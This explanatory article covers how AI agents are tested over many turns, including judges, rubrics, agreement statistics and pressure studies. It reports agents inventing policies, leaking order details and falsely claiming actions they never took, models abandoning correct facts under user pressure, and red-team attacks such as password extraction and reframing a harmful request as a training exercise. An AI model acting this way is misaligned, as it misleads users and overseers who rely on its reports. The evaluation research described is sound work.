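# Testing AI agents under pressure over many turns, and judging what they did

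## What is a multi-turn evaluation of an AI agent, and who does the judging?

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can take actions as well as write text. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working towards goals on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a means of running code, in a loop where it chooses each action based on the last result. An evaluation is a test of such a system. In a single-turn evaluation, the agent gets one prompt and gives one response, which is then scored. In a multi-turn evaluation, a user, usually a simulated one, talks with the agent over several exchanges, and the scoring can cover the whole conversation and the agent's actions during it.

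The system under test is the *target agent*. Testing an agent means testing the model and its surrounding software together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and the same model can behave differently if its tools or instructions change. The *tester* plays the user and applies the pressure the test calls for. A fixed script can do this, but a scripted reply such as "yes, that one" makes no sense if the agent asks an unexpected question, so many testers are language models. The *judge* is another language model, which scores or labels the record of the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an open-source auditing tool, has the same three roles but calls them target, auditor and judge. People can also judge, and their verdicts remain the standard for checking the models' verdicts, but human review is slow and expensive.

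The practice is recent. In 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to flag the offensive replies (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). Interactive benchmarks developed over the same period. *AgentBench* (2023) tested models in eight environments, and *WebArena* (2023) used programs to check the results of 812 web tasks. In 2024, *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, added a simulated customer and a written company policy.

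### Turns, steps and transcripts

Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, a paper from the payments company PayPal, give the basic units a precise form. Turn *t* begins with a message from the user, U_t, and ends when the agent sends its reply, Y_t. Between the two the agent may take a series of steps, S_t, each of them a tool call paired with the result that the tool returns. (More loosely, a *step* is any single model output or tool call.) One turn can therefore contain no tool calls or a dozen. The *trajectory* of a conversation with T turns is the full sequence

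τ = (U₁, S₁, Y₁, …, U_T, S_T, Y_T),

and the task counts as multi-turn once T is at least 2.

A *transcript* is the written record of a trajectory that a judge reads. Many developers, including Anthropic, use "transcript" and "trajectory" interchangeably, but the record can differ from what happened. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of 555 customer-relations tasks from the software company Salesforce, gives its judge only the user's instructions and the replies the user would see, without the tool calls. Such a judge cannot tell whether an agent issued a refund or only said it had.

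The judge works from a *rubric*, the written criteria and scale. Simply telling the judge to rate a conversation from 0 to 5 makes a poor rubric. Dubois and colleagues advise defining every point on the scale and giving examples on both sides of each boundary between grades. They also have the judge explain its grade before giving it and cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. To measure how often agents refused a task, they defined four grades: no refusal; a partial refusal followed by real progress; an indirect refusal, where the agent avoids the task without declining it; and a critical refusal, where it never attempts the task. To test the task itself, Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict.

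### The shop example

In an invented example, an online shop's agent must follow two rules: it may refund a purchase only within 30 days, and it may discuss an order only after an identity check. It has tools for checking identity, looking up orders, issuing refunds and escalating a case to a human colleague. The tester plays a customer who wants a refund after the 30 days have passed, and the conversation runs for five turns.

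1. The customer asks for a refund 45 days after the purchase. The agent refuses and cites the 30-day rule.
2. The customer claims that a colleague promised an exception. The agent replies that exceptions do exist, though nothing in its instructions or its tools supports this.
3. The customer asks about the order. The agent looks it up and reads out the details without checking who the customer is.
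4. The customer now treats the reply in turn 2 as a promise and demands that the shop keep it. The agent says that it has escalated the case. It has made no tool call.
5. The customer asks for the refund once more. The agent refuses, this time without naming the rule.

At the end, the shop's database is unchanged and no money has moved, as the shop wanted. But the agent has invented a policy, disclosed private information and reported an action it never took.

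### Three ways of scoring the same conversation

A *final-state check* compares the state of the world after the test with what it should be. In *τ-bench*, a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state the designers fixed in advance, and also searches the agent's replies for information the customer needed, such as a price. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product. The method is quick and objective and accepts any route to the right result, but it requires each task to have only one right result. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times, inspected those the agent seldom or never solved, and rewrote the simulated customer's instructions until no ambiguity remained.

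A final-state check passes the shop conversation because the database should stay unchanged, and it did. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation. For example, an agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent. Their retail policy also has a rule much like the shop's, that the agent must authenticate the customer before giving out order information. Breaking that rule doesn't affect the final state, because looking up an order writes nothing to the database.

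The log of the conversation does hold the evidence, and a program can apply a *fixed rule* to it. The rule may require a tool call, forbid one, or set the order in which calls must come. Banerjee and colleagues build much of their benchmark this way. Each task has its own list of checks, and the agent succeeds only if every check on the list passes:

Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_n, with each c equal to 0 or 1.

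Under this formula, a run fails if a required transaction is missing, however polite the reply, or if the agent attempts a forbidden action, even if the tool rejects the call or the final outcome is correct. The list also includes checks on the final state, which catch errors that rules about the log can miss. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The reply, the choice of tools and their order all passed, and the only sign of the error was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

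For the shop, the rule "no order lookup before an identity check" flags turn 3 every time, at almost no cost. Rules do much worse with language. Dubois and colleagues first tried to find refusals by searching agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals that used none of those words, and the wording changed from one generation of models to the next. Turn 4 is difficult for the same reason. A program can confirm that the agent made no escalation call, but it must also recognise that the agent claimed to have made one, and the agent can claim this without the word "escalated" by saying "I've passed this on to my manager".

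The remaining option is a *judge reading the transcript*. A judge can compare the claim in turn 2 with the shop's policy and notice that the refusal in turn 5 gives no reason. It can also catch the false report in turn 4 if the transcript includes the tool calls. Such reports are common enough to matter. Banerjee and colleagues describe an agent that claims to have issued a refund but never calls the tool. Across the sixteen systems they tested, 650 runs passed the judge's check of the reply but failed the task as a whole. Not all of those runs involved false claims, but all of them would have passed on the reply alone. Their judge cannot overrule the programmed checks. A judge is flexible, but its verdict can change from one reading to the next, and somebody has to compare its verdicts with people's before relying on it.

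Most serious evaluations combine the three methods. Anthropic's sample test for a refund conversation checks that the ticket ends as resolved and the refund as processed, requires calls to the identity, refund and confirmation tools, and asks a judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. The methods can also overlap. A realistic database takes a lot of work to build, and AppWorld, an earlier benchmark, needed about 60,000 lines of code for its simulated world alone. Chuang and colleagues instead use a language model to infer from the conversation and tool calls what the database would contain, and a judge compares that inferred state with the expected one. They call this state-based evaluation, and it does aim to check the final state, but it is only as reliable as the models that infer and judge that state.

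### Agreement and error

Chuang and colleagues report that their judge and human experts agree more than 90% of the time. This figure is *raw agreement*, the share of transcripts on which the judge and people give the same verdict. Papers on judges quote it more readily than any other measure, but how much it means depends on how common failures are. Suppose people read 100 transcripts and find 10 failures. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with them on 90 but catches none of the failures. The table compares this judge with a second one, which flags 7 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound transcripts.

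| Measure | What it is | Judge that passes everything | Judge that flags 7 failures and 9 sound transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of all transcripts with matching verdicts | 90% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | 0 | 0.47 |
| Precision | Share of flagged transcripts that are real failures | undefined (none flagged) | 44% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of real failures that the judge flags | 0% | 70% |
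| Specificity | Share of sound transcripts that the judge clears | 100% | 90% |

By raw agreement the useless judge wins. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach if each voted independently at its own usual rate. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

People pass 90% of the transcripts and the first judge passes 100%, so the agreement expected by chance is P_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. For the second judge, P_e is 0.772 and kappa is 0.47. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of kappa, in which values above 0.8 are strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are moderate.

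The correction is large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. On MT-Bench, a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

Kappa can also mislead when failures are very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, the model Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to how rarely the agents committed those violations. If 100 transcripts contain one failure and the judge flags a different transcript, the judge and the human labels agree on 98 and kappa is −0.01. Some researchers therefore report raw agreement next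 to kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. The low kappa in this example does partly reflect a real error, because the judge missed the only failure, but one failure is too few to measure a judge by. Dubois and colleagues recommend a better remedy, which is to choose test transcripts so that every grade on the rubric appears, and to collect or construct more cases of any grade that is scarce.

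*Sensitivity* and *specificity* avoid the problem by treating failures and sound transcripts separately, whereas *precision* depends on how common failures are. If the second judge read 1,000 transcripts with only 10 failures among them, at the same error rates it would flag 7 of the failures and 99 sound transcripts. Sensitivity and specificity would stay at 70% and 90%, but precision would fall from 44% to 7%. Anyone comparing published figures also has to know which outcome counts as "positive", which here is failure. If success were the positive class, sensitivity and specificity would trade places and precision would be a different quantity.

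A single number is still useful for choosing between judges, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The paper compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of them violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the rest; the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher raw agreement, 90% to 85%, but the first has a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. J gives both kinds of error rate equal weight, so a shop that fears a privacy breach far more than a false alarm may have good reason to look at sensitivity on its own.

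All of these measures assume that the human labels are correct. Luo and Gao (2026), who describe judging customer-facing agents at Meta in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, warn against this assumption. Reviewers who approve nearly everything agree with one another very closely. When they start to look harder and find more of the real defects, their agreement can fall while their labels improve. Luo and Gao therefore score both human reviewers and LLM judges against a separately audited set of labels.

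## What do tests of single answers miss?

The shop's agent got its first answer right, and a test that ended there would have passed it. The agent disclosed order details in turn 3, but it might equally have done so if a customer had asked for them in an opening message, so the extra turn just gave it another chance to fail. Its false report in turn 4 depended on the earlier turns, because the customer was holding it to the exception it had invented in turn 2.

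Longer tests find more failures for three reasons. Every turn gives the agent another chance to fail (*repeated chances*). A tester that reads the replies can learn which approach is working (*tester learning*). And the agent rereads its own earlier words before each reply, which can change what it does next (*history effects*). Only history effects make the agent itself get worse as the conversation goes on. The other two can raise the failure rate even if the agent is as reliable at turn 25 as at turn 1.

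### The arithmetic of repeated chances

Suppose an agent has a 2% risk of failing at every turn, whatever happened before. Its chance of getting through 25 turns without a failure is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) estimate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of having made no errors falls to a given level, s. If the agent succeeds at each step with probability p, the answer is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, which is 34 for p = 0.98 and s = 0.5. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, since it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one.

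To see whether an agent is getting worse, researchers need the risk at each turn as well as the total. Let T be the turn of the first failure. The *risk of first failure* at turn t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

which is the share of conversations still clean at the start of turn t that fail during it. The chance of at least one failure by turn n is then

F(n) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

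F(n), the probability of at least one failure within n turns, can never fall as n grows, so a chart of failures rising with conversation length isn't evidence of accumulation. Accumulation should raise h(t), the probability of failing at turn t given no earlier failure.

Even h(t) can mislead when some questions are riskier than others. Suppose that half of 100 test questions carry a 30% risk of failure at every turn and the other half carry 1%. The average risk at turn 1 is 15.5%. By turn 11, nearly all the conversations on the risky questions have failed, so the average risk among the remaining conversations is about 2%, although the risk on each question is the same as before. The loss of high-risk conversations could also hide a real rise in risk on individual questions, so controls are needed to separate this effect from real changes in risk.

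### Which controls separate the causes

The useful controls vary who remembers what, while the number of attempts stays the same.

| Design | Tester remembers earlier attempts | Target remembers earlier attempts | What can add failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh independent attempts | No | No | Repeated chances |
| Target without memory | Yes | No | Repeated chances, tester learning |
| Full history | Yes | Yes | Repeated chances, tester learning, history effects |

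Giving the tester a memory and changing nothing else measures how much the tester learns. Giving the target a memory too is a rougher control, because the target then sees the tester's earlier messages as well as its own replies, and may notice the repeated attempts. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the agent's own words by holding the user's messages fixed and changing only the agent's replies. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, uses a simpler version, applying the same pressure either in the prompt that contains the question or in a second message, after the model has committed to a written answer.

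### A tester that learns

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests targets that don't remember earlier attempts. Each of its 21 scenarios gives the target a job and lets the tester write some of the text that the target will read. In one, a coding assistant must keep secret another user's password, which is in its context. In another, an assistant recommends whether a conference should accept a paper, and the tester writes the authors' rebuttal. The tester has up to 15 attempts and sees its earlier messages, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback, but the target starts each attempt in a new session. A program checks the target's output, for example for the password or for an acceptance that the reviewers' scores don't support.

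Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both tester and target, in a total of 945 runs. When only the first attempt counted, testers succeeded in 0% of runs against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% of runs against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The overall success rate rose from 0.3% after one attempt to 3.7% after three, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen, and was still rising when the runs ended.

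These targets have no memory, so history effects cannot explain the rise. Repeated chances might explain some of it. A constant 0.3% risk per attempt would add up to only 4.7% by the fifteenth attempt, but three first-attempt successes are too few to estimate that risk precisely, and a true risk of 0.9% would add up to 13%. A control on three scenarios provides better evidence. Jain and colleagues removed the tester's memory but still gave it 15 attempts. The tester succeeded in none of 36 runs without memory, compared with 13 of 36 with it. Some of that gap may arise because a tester that cannot see its past attempts keeps repeating them.

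The tester mostly learned how to attack the specific model it was testing. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of messages, which worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against the other two. Replaying attacks recorded against one model will therefore tend to understate what an adaptive tester could find in another. The choice of tester also matters, since Opus succeeded in 53 of its 315 runs as tester and GPT-5.4 in 17.

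A further experiment gave the target a memory, and the effect depended on the tester's instructions. With instructions written for separate sessions, the tester's successes fell from 31 of 54 runs to 17, almost entirely because of one scenario in which the target extracts action items from meeting notes. With instructions written for a continuing conversation, successes rose from 2 of 54 to 8. So an agent's history can protect it, perhaps because repeated attempts look suspicious side by side, but it can also give a tester something to build on.

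### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations where both sides remember the earlier turns. They wrote only the 200 opening questions in advance. Half of these contain a false presupposition, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half ask for advice that takes a stereotype for granted. The targets were four production systems and three variants of Olmo 3, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 5 played a sincere but mistaken user who made a new argument in each message and never gave in. It read the target's latest reply before choosing each argument from a menu of 23 fallacies and plain disagreement.

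Sonnet 5 also scored every reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for a *collapse*. In a collapse, the target asserts the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Apologising or quietly dropping the subject doesn't count. Each conversation ended at the first collapse or after 25 turns. A human annotator checked 100 of the scores and agreed with 88% of them (kappa 0.76).

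The table gives the results for the production systems on the false presuppositions. The risks per turn are averages calculated from the published totals. For example, 98 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 100 conversations were sound after turn 1 and 75 after turn 5, so its average risk per turn over the next four turns was 1 − (75/98)^(1/4), or about 6%.

| Target | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Risk per turn, turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
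|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 15% | 32% | too few left | too few left | too few left |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The totals include the 2 to 8 conversations per system in which the first answer was wrong. For the two Olmo variants trained as assistants, the first answer was wrong in 37 of 100 conversations, and the totals reached 88% and 90%. Every production system resisted pressure better on the stereotypes, with totals between 20% and 62% at turn 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because safety training penalises endorsing a stereotype, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user.

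Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate how often models give way, and their totals support this. The totals are weaker evidence that pressure accumulates. Gemini's risk per turn doubled after turn 5, but the other three systems' risk stayed level or fell, so the extra failures could come largely from having more turns in which to fail. The sorting of easy questions from hard ones could be hiding a rise in risk. However, they also found that a drop in a target's score did not reliably predict a later collapse, and that some targets weakened and then recovered, which also counts against gradual erosion.

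An adaptive tester caused more collapses than a prepared script. Tang and colleagues compared the two only on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations with the adaptive tester and 20% with the script, taken from an earlier benchmark. When they limited the adaptive tester to the four strategies behind the script, the rate was 33%. This suggests that somewhat less than half of the gap comes from responding to what the target has just said, and the rest from having more arguments to choose from. The target's score dropped after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain disagreements. The tester chose when to use emotional appeals, so it may have used them when the target was already wavering.

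Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. For the four targets whose reasoning was available, Claude Fable 5 checked whether the correct position still appeared there when the model gave in, and found it in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the target and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek kept to the correct position until turn 12. In its reasoning, it then described agreeing as a lie and planned a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model replies as it does. But if the correct position usually survives there, a test of what the model knows would have missed the problem, however many questions it contained.

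SPINE's targets had no tools, so these results cover only what a model says under pressure. An agent that concedes a point about a refund may or may not then pay it.

### Decline without an adversary

Performance can also fall when nobody is trying to cause a failure. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 ordinary tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

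Fifteen models did 39% worse on average when an instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Putting the same pieces in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so missing information does not explain the loss. Repeated attempts do not explain it either, because a conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, which made each extra turn another chance to succeed. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The models mostly became less consistent. Scores in a model's best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

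Laban and colleagues found that models guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. One of their comparisons comes close to isolating this effect. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the instructions one piece at a time, and 76.6 when a final message repeated all the pieces. It scored 90.9 when one message in a fresh conversation listed the same pieces. Since the last two cases ended with the same information, the 14-point gap between them must come from the earlier conversation, much of which was GPT-4o's own replies.

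*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the drop mainly to models misreading what users mean. It points out that the simulated users never correct a wrong assumption, whereas a real customer might say at once that the agent has the wrong order. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Misreading helps to explain why models guess wrongly, but GPT-4o's wrong guesses seem to have kept hurting its answers after the user had given all the details.

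Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the original experiment with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They still found a decline, though its size varied a good deal between models and tasks. They then replayed 2,973 finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller controlled subset the gain was 0.069, and it was almost the same when the filler was as long as the original replies, so the content of those replies mattered more than their length.

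A small average effect can hide large effects in particular conversations. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the final score. With about six replacements per conversation, one may succeed by luck, so they compared edited replays with unedited ones on a subset of conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. The edited replays still did better.

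Sinha and colleagues manipulated the history more directly. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked for a running total as the words came in. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the history. This is accumulation in the strict sense, because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely.

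Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Reasoning helped less in Laban and colleagues' conversations, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the other models. A model can catch an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum, but it may mistake its early guess about what the user wants for part of the task. Models are also more reliable on easy steps. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a family of models that had failed at keeping running totals stayed accurate when the model wrote down a counter and added one at each step.

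A conversation's history affects later answers more in some cases than in others, and in ordinary conversations the effect can be small. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its later answers unchanged. In some conversations, however, errors spread from one reply to the next. Training can reduce the decline in performance over many turns. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) brought small models back to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance.

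### When failures come at once

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a report on AI and climate information. One of its tests challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and then with fabricated evidence. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News story, reports that every model changed some of its correct answers and that roughly eight in ten of these changes came at the first objection. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by a total of 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

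It is unclear how far this applies to any one product because the report gives no results by model for this test, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. In Illingworth's 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, none changed its answer at the first objection, although ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations.

A test of single answers would have marked every one of the changed climate answers in the UNESCO result correct, because the first objection comes in the second turn. One objection would have exposed about four-fifths of them, so the result, taken at face value, is a good argument against very long tests. ADVERSA, an automated attack study, also supports shorter tests, since three of its four breaches came in round one.

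A single-turn test is enough to reject an agent that already fails on opening messages. It can also estimate the risk of at least one failure over many turns, if the test messages resemble those of a real conversation and earlier turns don't change the chance of failure. This takes many tests, though. To keep the risk over 25 turns below 5%, the risk per turn must be below about 0.2%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes roughly 1,460 single-turn tests without a failure. These tests may still take less computation than long conversations. If an agent rereads the whole conversation at each turn and all turns are equally long, it reads 13 times as much in one 25-turn conversation as in 25 separate questions.

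Single-turn tests also suit an agent that handles one message per session, such as one that sorts incoming documents. But if outsiders can write those messages, the tester should be able to learn from earlier attempts, because the targets that Jain and colleagues tested looked almost perfectly safe on the first attempt.

Adding one objection to each question is an easy way to improve tests of conversational agents, but it cannot fully replace longer tests. On SPINE's stereotype questions, GPT-5.6 Terra had not collapsed once by turn 5, while Claude Sonnet 5 had collapsed on 9 of 100. By turn 25, Terra had collapsed on 20 and Sonnet on 21.

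## How is pressure applied over many turns, and what can spoil the test?

A long test needs someone to write the user's side, and people are too slow to do this thousands of times. Petri, the auditing tool mentioned earlier, uses a language model to write it. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Anthropic has since handed it to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, and says it did so to keep the tool independent of any AI lab. Meridian Labs now develops Petri 3.0 with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute, and supplies more than 170 scenarios with it.

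### From a paragraph of instructions to a transcript

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* sets out the procedure. For the shop's agent it would run like this.

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, often just a paragraph, which describes the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. Here it might ask for an impatient customer who wants a late refund, and for any sign that the agent invents an exception.
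2. The tester plans the scenario and writes the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It also declares the agent's tools, such as an order lookup, and sends the first message.
3. The agent replies or calls a tool. No real code runs when it calls one. The tester makes up the result, including the details of any order the agent looks up.
4. The tester reads the agent's output and chooses its next move, which may be another message, a tool result, a new tool or a *rollback* to an earlier point in the conversation.
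5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the tester ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of a list of behaviours and cites the messages that support each score.

Made-up tool results save a lot of work, since nobody has to build a working shop. But the tester must keep them consistent. If an order is dated March in turn 3 and May in turn 5, the agent may give a wrong answer through no fault of its own, or realise that the shop isn't real.

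After a rollback, the tester remembers the abandoned branch but the agent does not. If the agent refuses an angry customer, the tester can return to the start and try a friendly one. This is the "target without memory" design from the previous section. It finds failures efficiently but is a poor way to estimate how common they are. If one branch in eight ends badly, the agent is capable of the failure, but a customer who has only one conversation is less likely to see it than a tester who can try several branches.

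Petri's judge also scores the test itself. It checks whether the tester carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation kept repeating itself, and how plausible the setup looked. Meridian Labs advises reading these scores before trusting the agent's scores.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri is mainly for exploring what an agent might do. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring how often it does one particular thing. Bloom works in four stages:

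- **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and works out what would count as an instance and why it matters.
- **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios, each with its own user, system prompt and setting.
- **Rollout.** The tester plays the user and makes up the tool results, as in Petri, but without rollbacks.
- **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second model writes a report on the whole set.

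The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models and four behaviours. The current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, keeps the scenario-writing stages and uses Petri to run and score the conversations.

A Bloom conversation stops when the tester judges that it has drawn out the behaviour, or at the turn limit. One of the four behaviours was self-preferential bias, where a model that should be a neutral judge favours its own work. In tests for this bias with a 25-turn limit, the tester stopped early in 45% of conversations. Stopping early saves computation but removes the agent's chance to correct itself. Gupta and colleagues tended to elicit less of this bias when they allowed more than one turn, because models sometimes backed away from a biased first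 answer. A score for the whole conversation can therefore fall as the conversation gets longer, unlike the chance of at least one failure.

### Kinds of pressure

Most pressure in these tests takes a few forms. The user may claim authority, for example by saying that a manager has approved the request. They may use urgency or emotion to give the agent a reason to skip a check. They may ask a question based on a false premise, such as how to use an exception that doesn't exist. Only a test with several turns can also let the user build on an earlier concession, as the shop's customer did in turn 4 by treating the agent's mistake as a promise.

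More forceful testing does not always produce more failures, and a tester that only insists would miss some. Gupta and colleagues found that forceful, persuasive or manipulative testers brought out no more self-preferential bias than milder ones. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the tester announced the harm. It was more likely to go along when the harm was part of routine work, built up gradually or followed friendly conversation, often after noting the problem in its own reasoning.

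### Fixed scripts and adaptive testers

A fixed script gives every agent the same messages, so a researcher can repeat the test exactly or change a single word and compare the results. But the script cannot follow up on what the agent says. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises MT-Bench and its variants for this, arguing that user messages written in advance make conversations shallow and unnatural. Scripts also expose fewer failures, as Tang and colleagues saw when they tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

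Tests with an adaptive tester are much harder to repeat. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports 160 tests of whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would sabotage code, made up of 16 scenarios run five times under each of two conditions. With ordinary seed instructions, the tester made up new files, a new task and a new amount of pressure in every run, so five repeats were more like five different tests on one topic. The other condition used a *blueprint*, which fixes the files, system prompt, tools and user's character in advance but leaves the conversation open. Repeats with a blueprint were similar enough to compare. Neither condition produced a clear case of sabotage. When the judge flagged a run under ordinary instructions, it was often because the tester had nudged the agent towards sabotage. The blueprints included an instruction not to do this, which the tester mostly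 followed.

An agent's behaviour can vary by chance even when the scenario is fixed. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were steady for scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour being tested. In the other scenarios, small differences in the conversation could change whether the behaviour appeared, so a single run of one of them is weak evidence about the agent.

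An adaptive tester is better than a script for finding failures. A script made from a conversation in which the agent failed is an easy way to check whether a repair has worked. Such scripts are poor for comparing agents, because an attack recorded against one model rarely works on another.

### When the tester fails

An agent that no one has really tested can look safe. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The first is that the model acting as the tester refuses to write attacks, because most commercial models have safety training. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write them. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to write the attacks.

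The second problem is drift. In trial conversations of up to 30 turns, the new tester began to lose track of its goal after about 15. It copied the target's helpful tone, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights instead of attacking it. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the tester's training, which used only single messages. A chart of the target's behaviour in those turns would make it appear to resist pressure, although the tester had stopped applying any.

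For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to 10 rounds and told the tester not to adopt the target's tone. The tester attacked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with five harmful goals for each and one conversation per goal. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a breach, three of them in round one. In the other breach, GPT-5.2 refused at first but complied in round two, after the tester presented the same request as a training exercise.

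The tester still refused to write an attack three times, always against Gemini, so Gemini had nothing to resist in those rounds. The paper warns that this makes Gemini look more resistant than it is, and describes the loss as 3 of 10 possible turns. But its averages imply 41 rounds against Gemini, so the loss was about 7% of rounds. Two of the three lost rounds were in one conversation, where they may have mattered more. In any case, with five conversations per model, the difference between Claude's two breaches and one each for the others could easily be chance.

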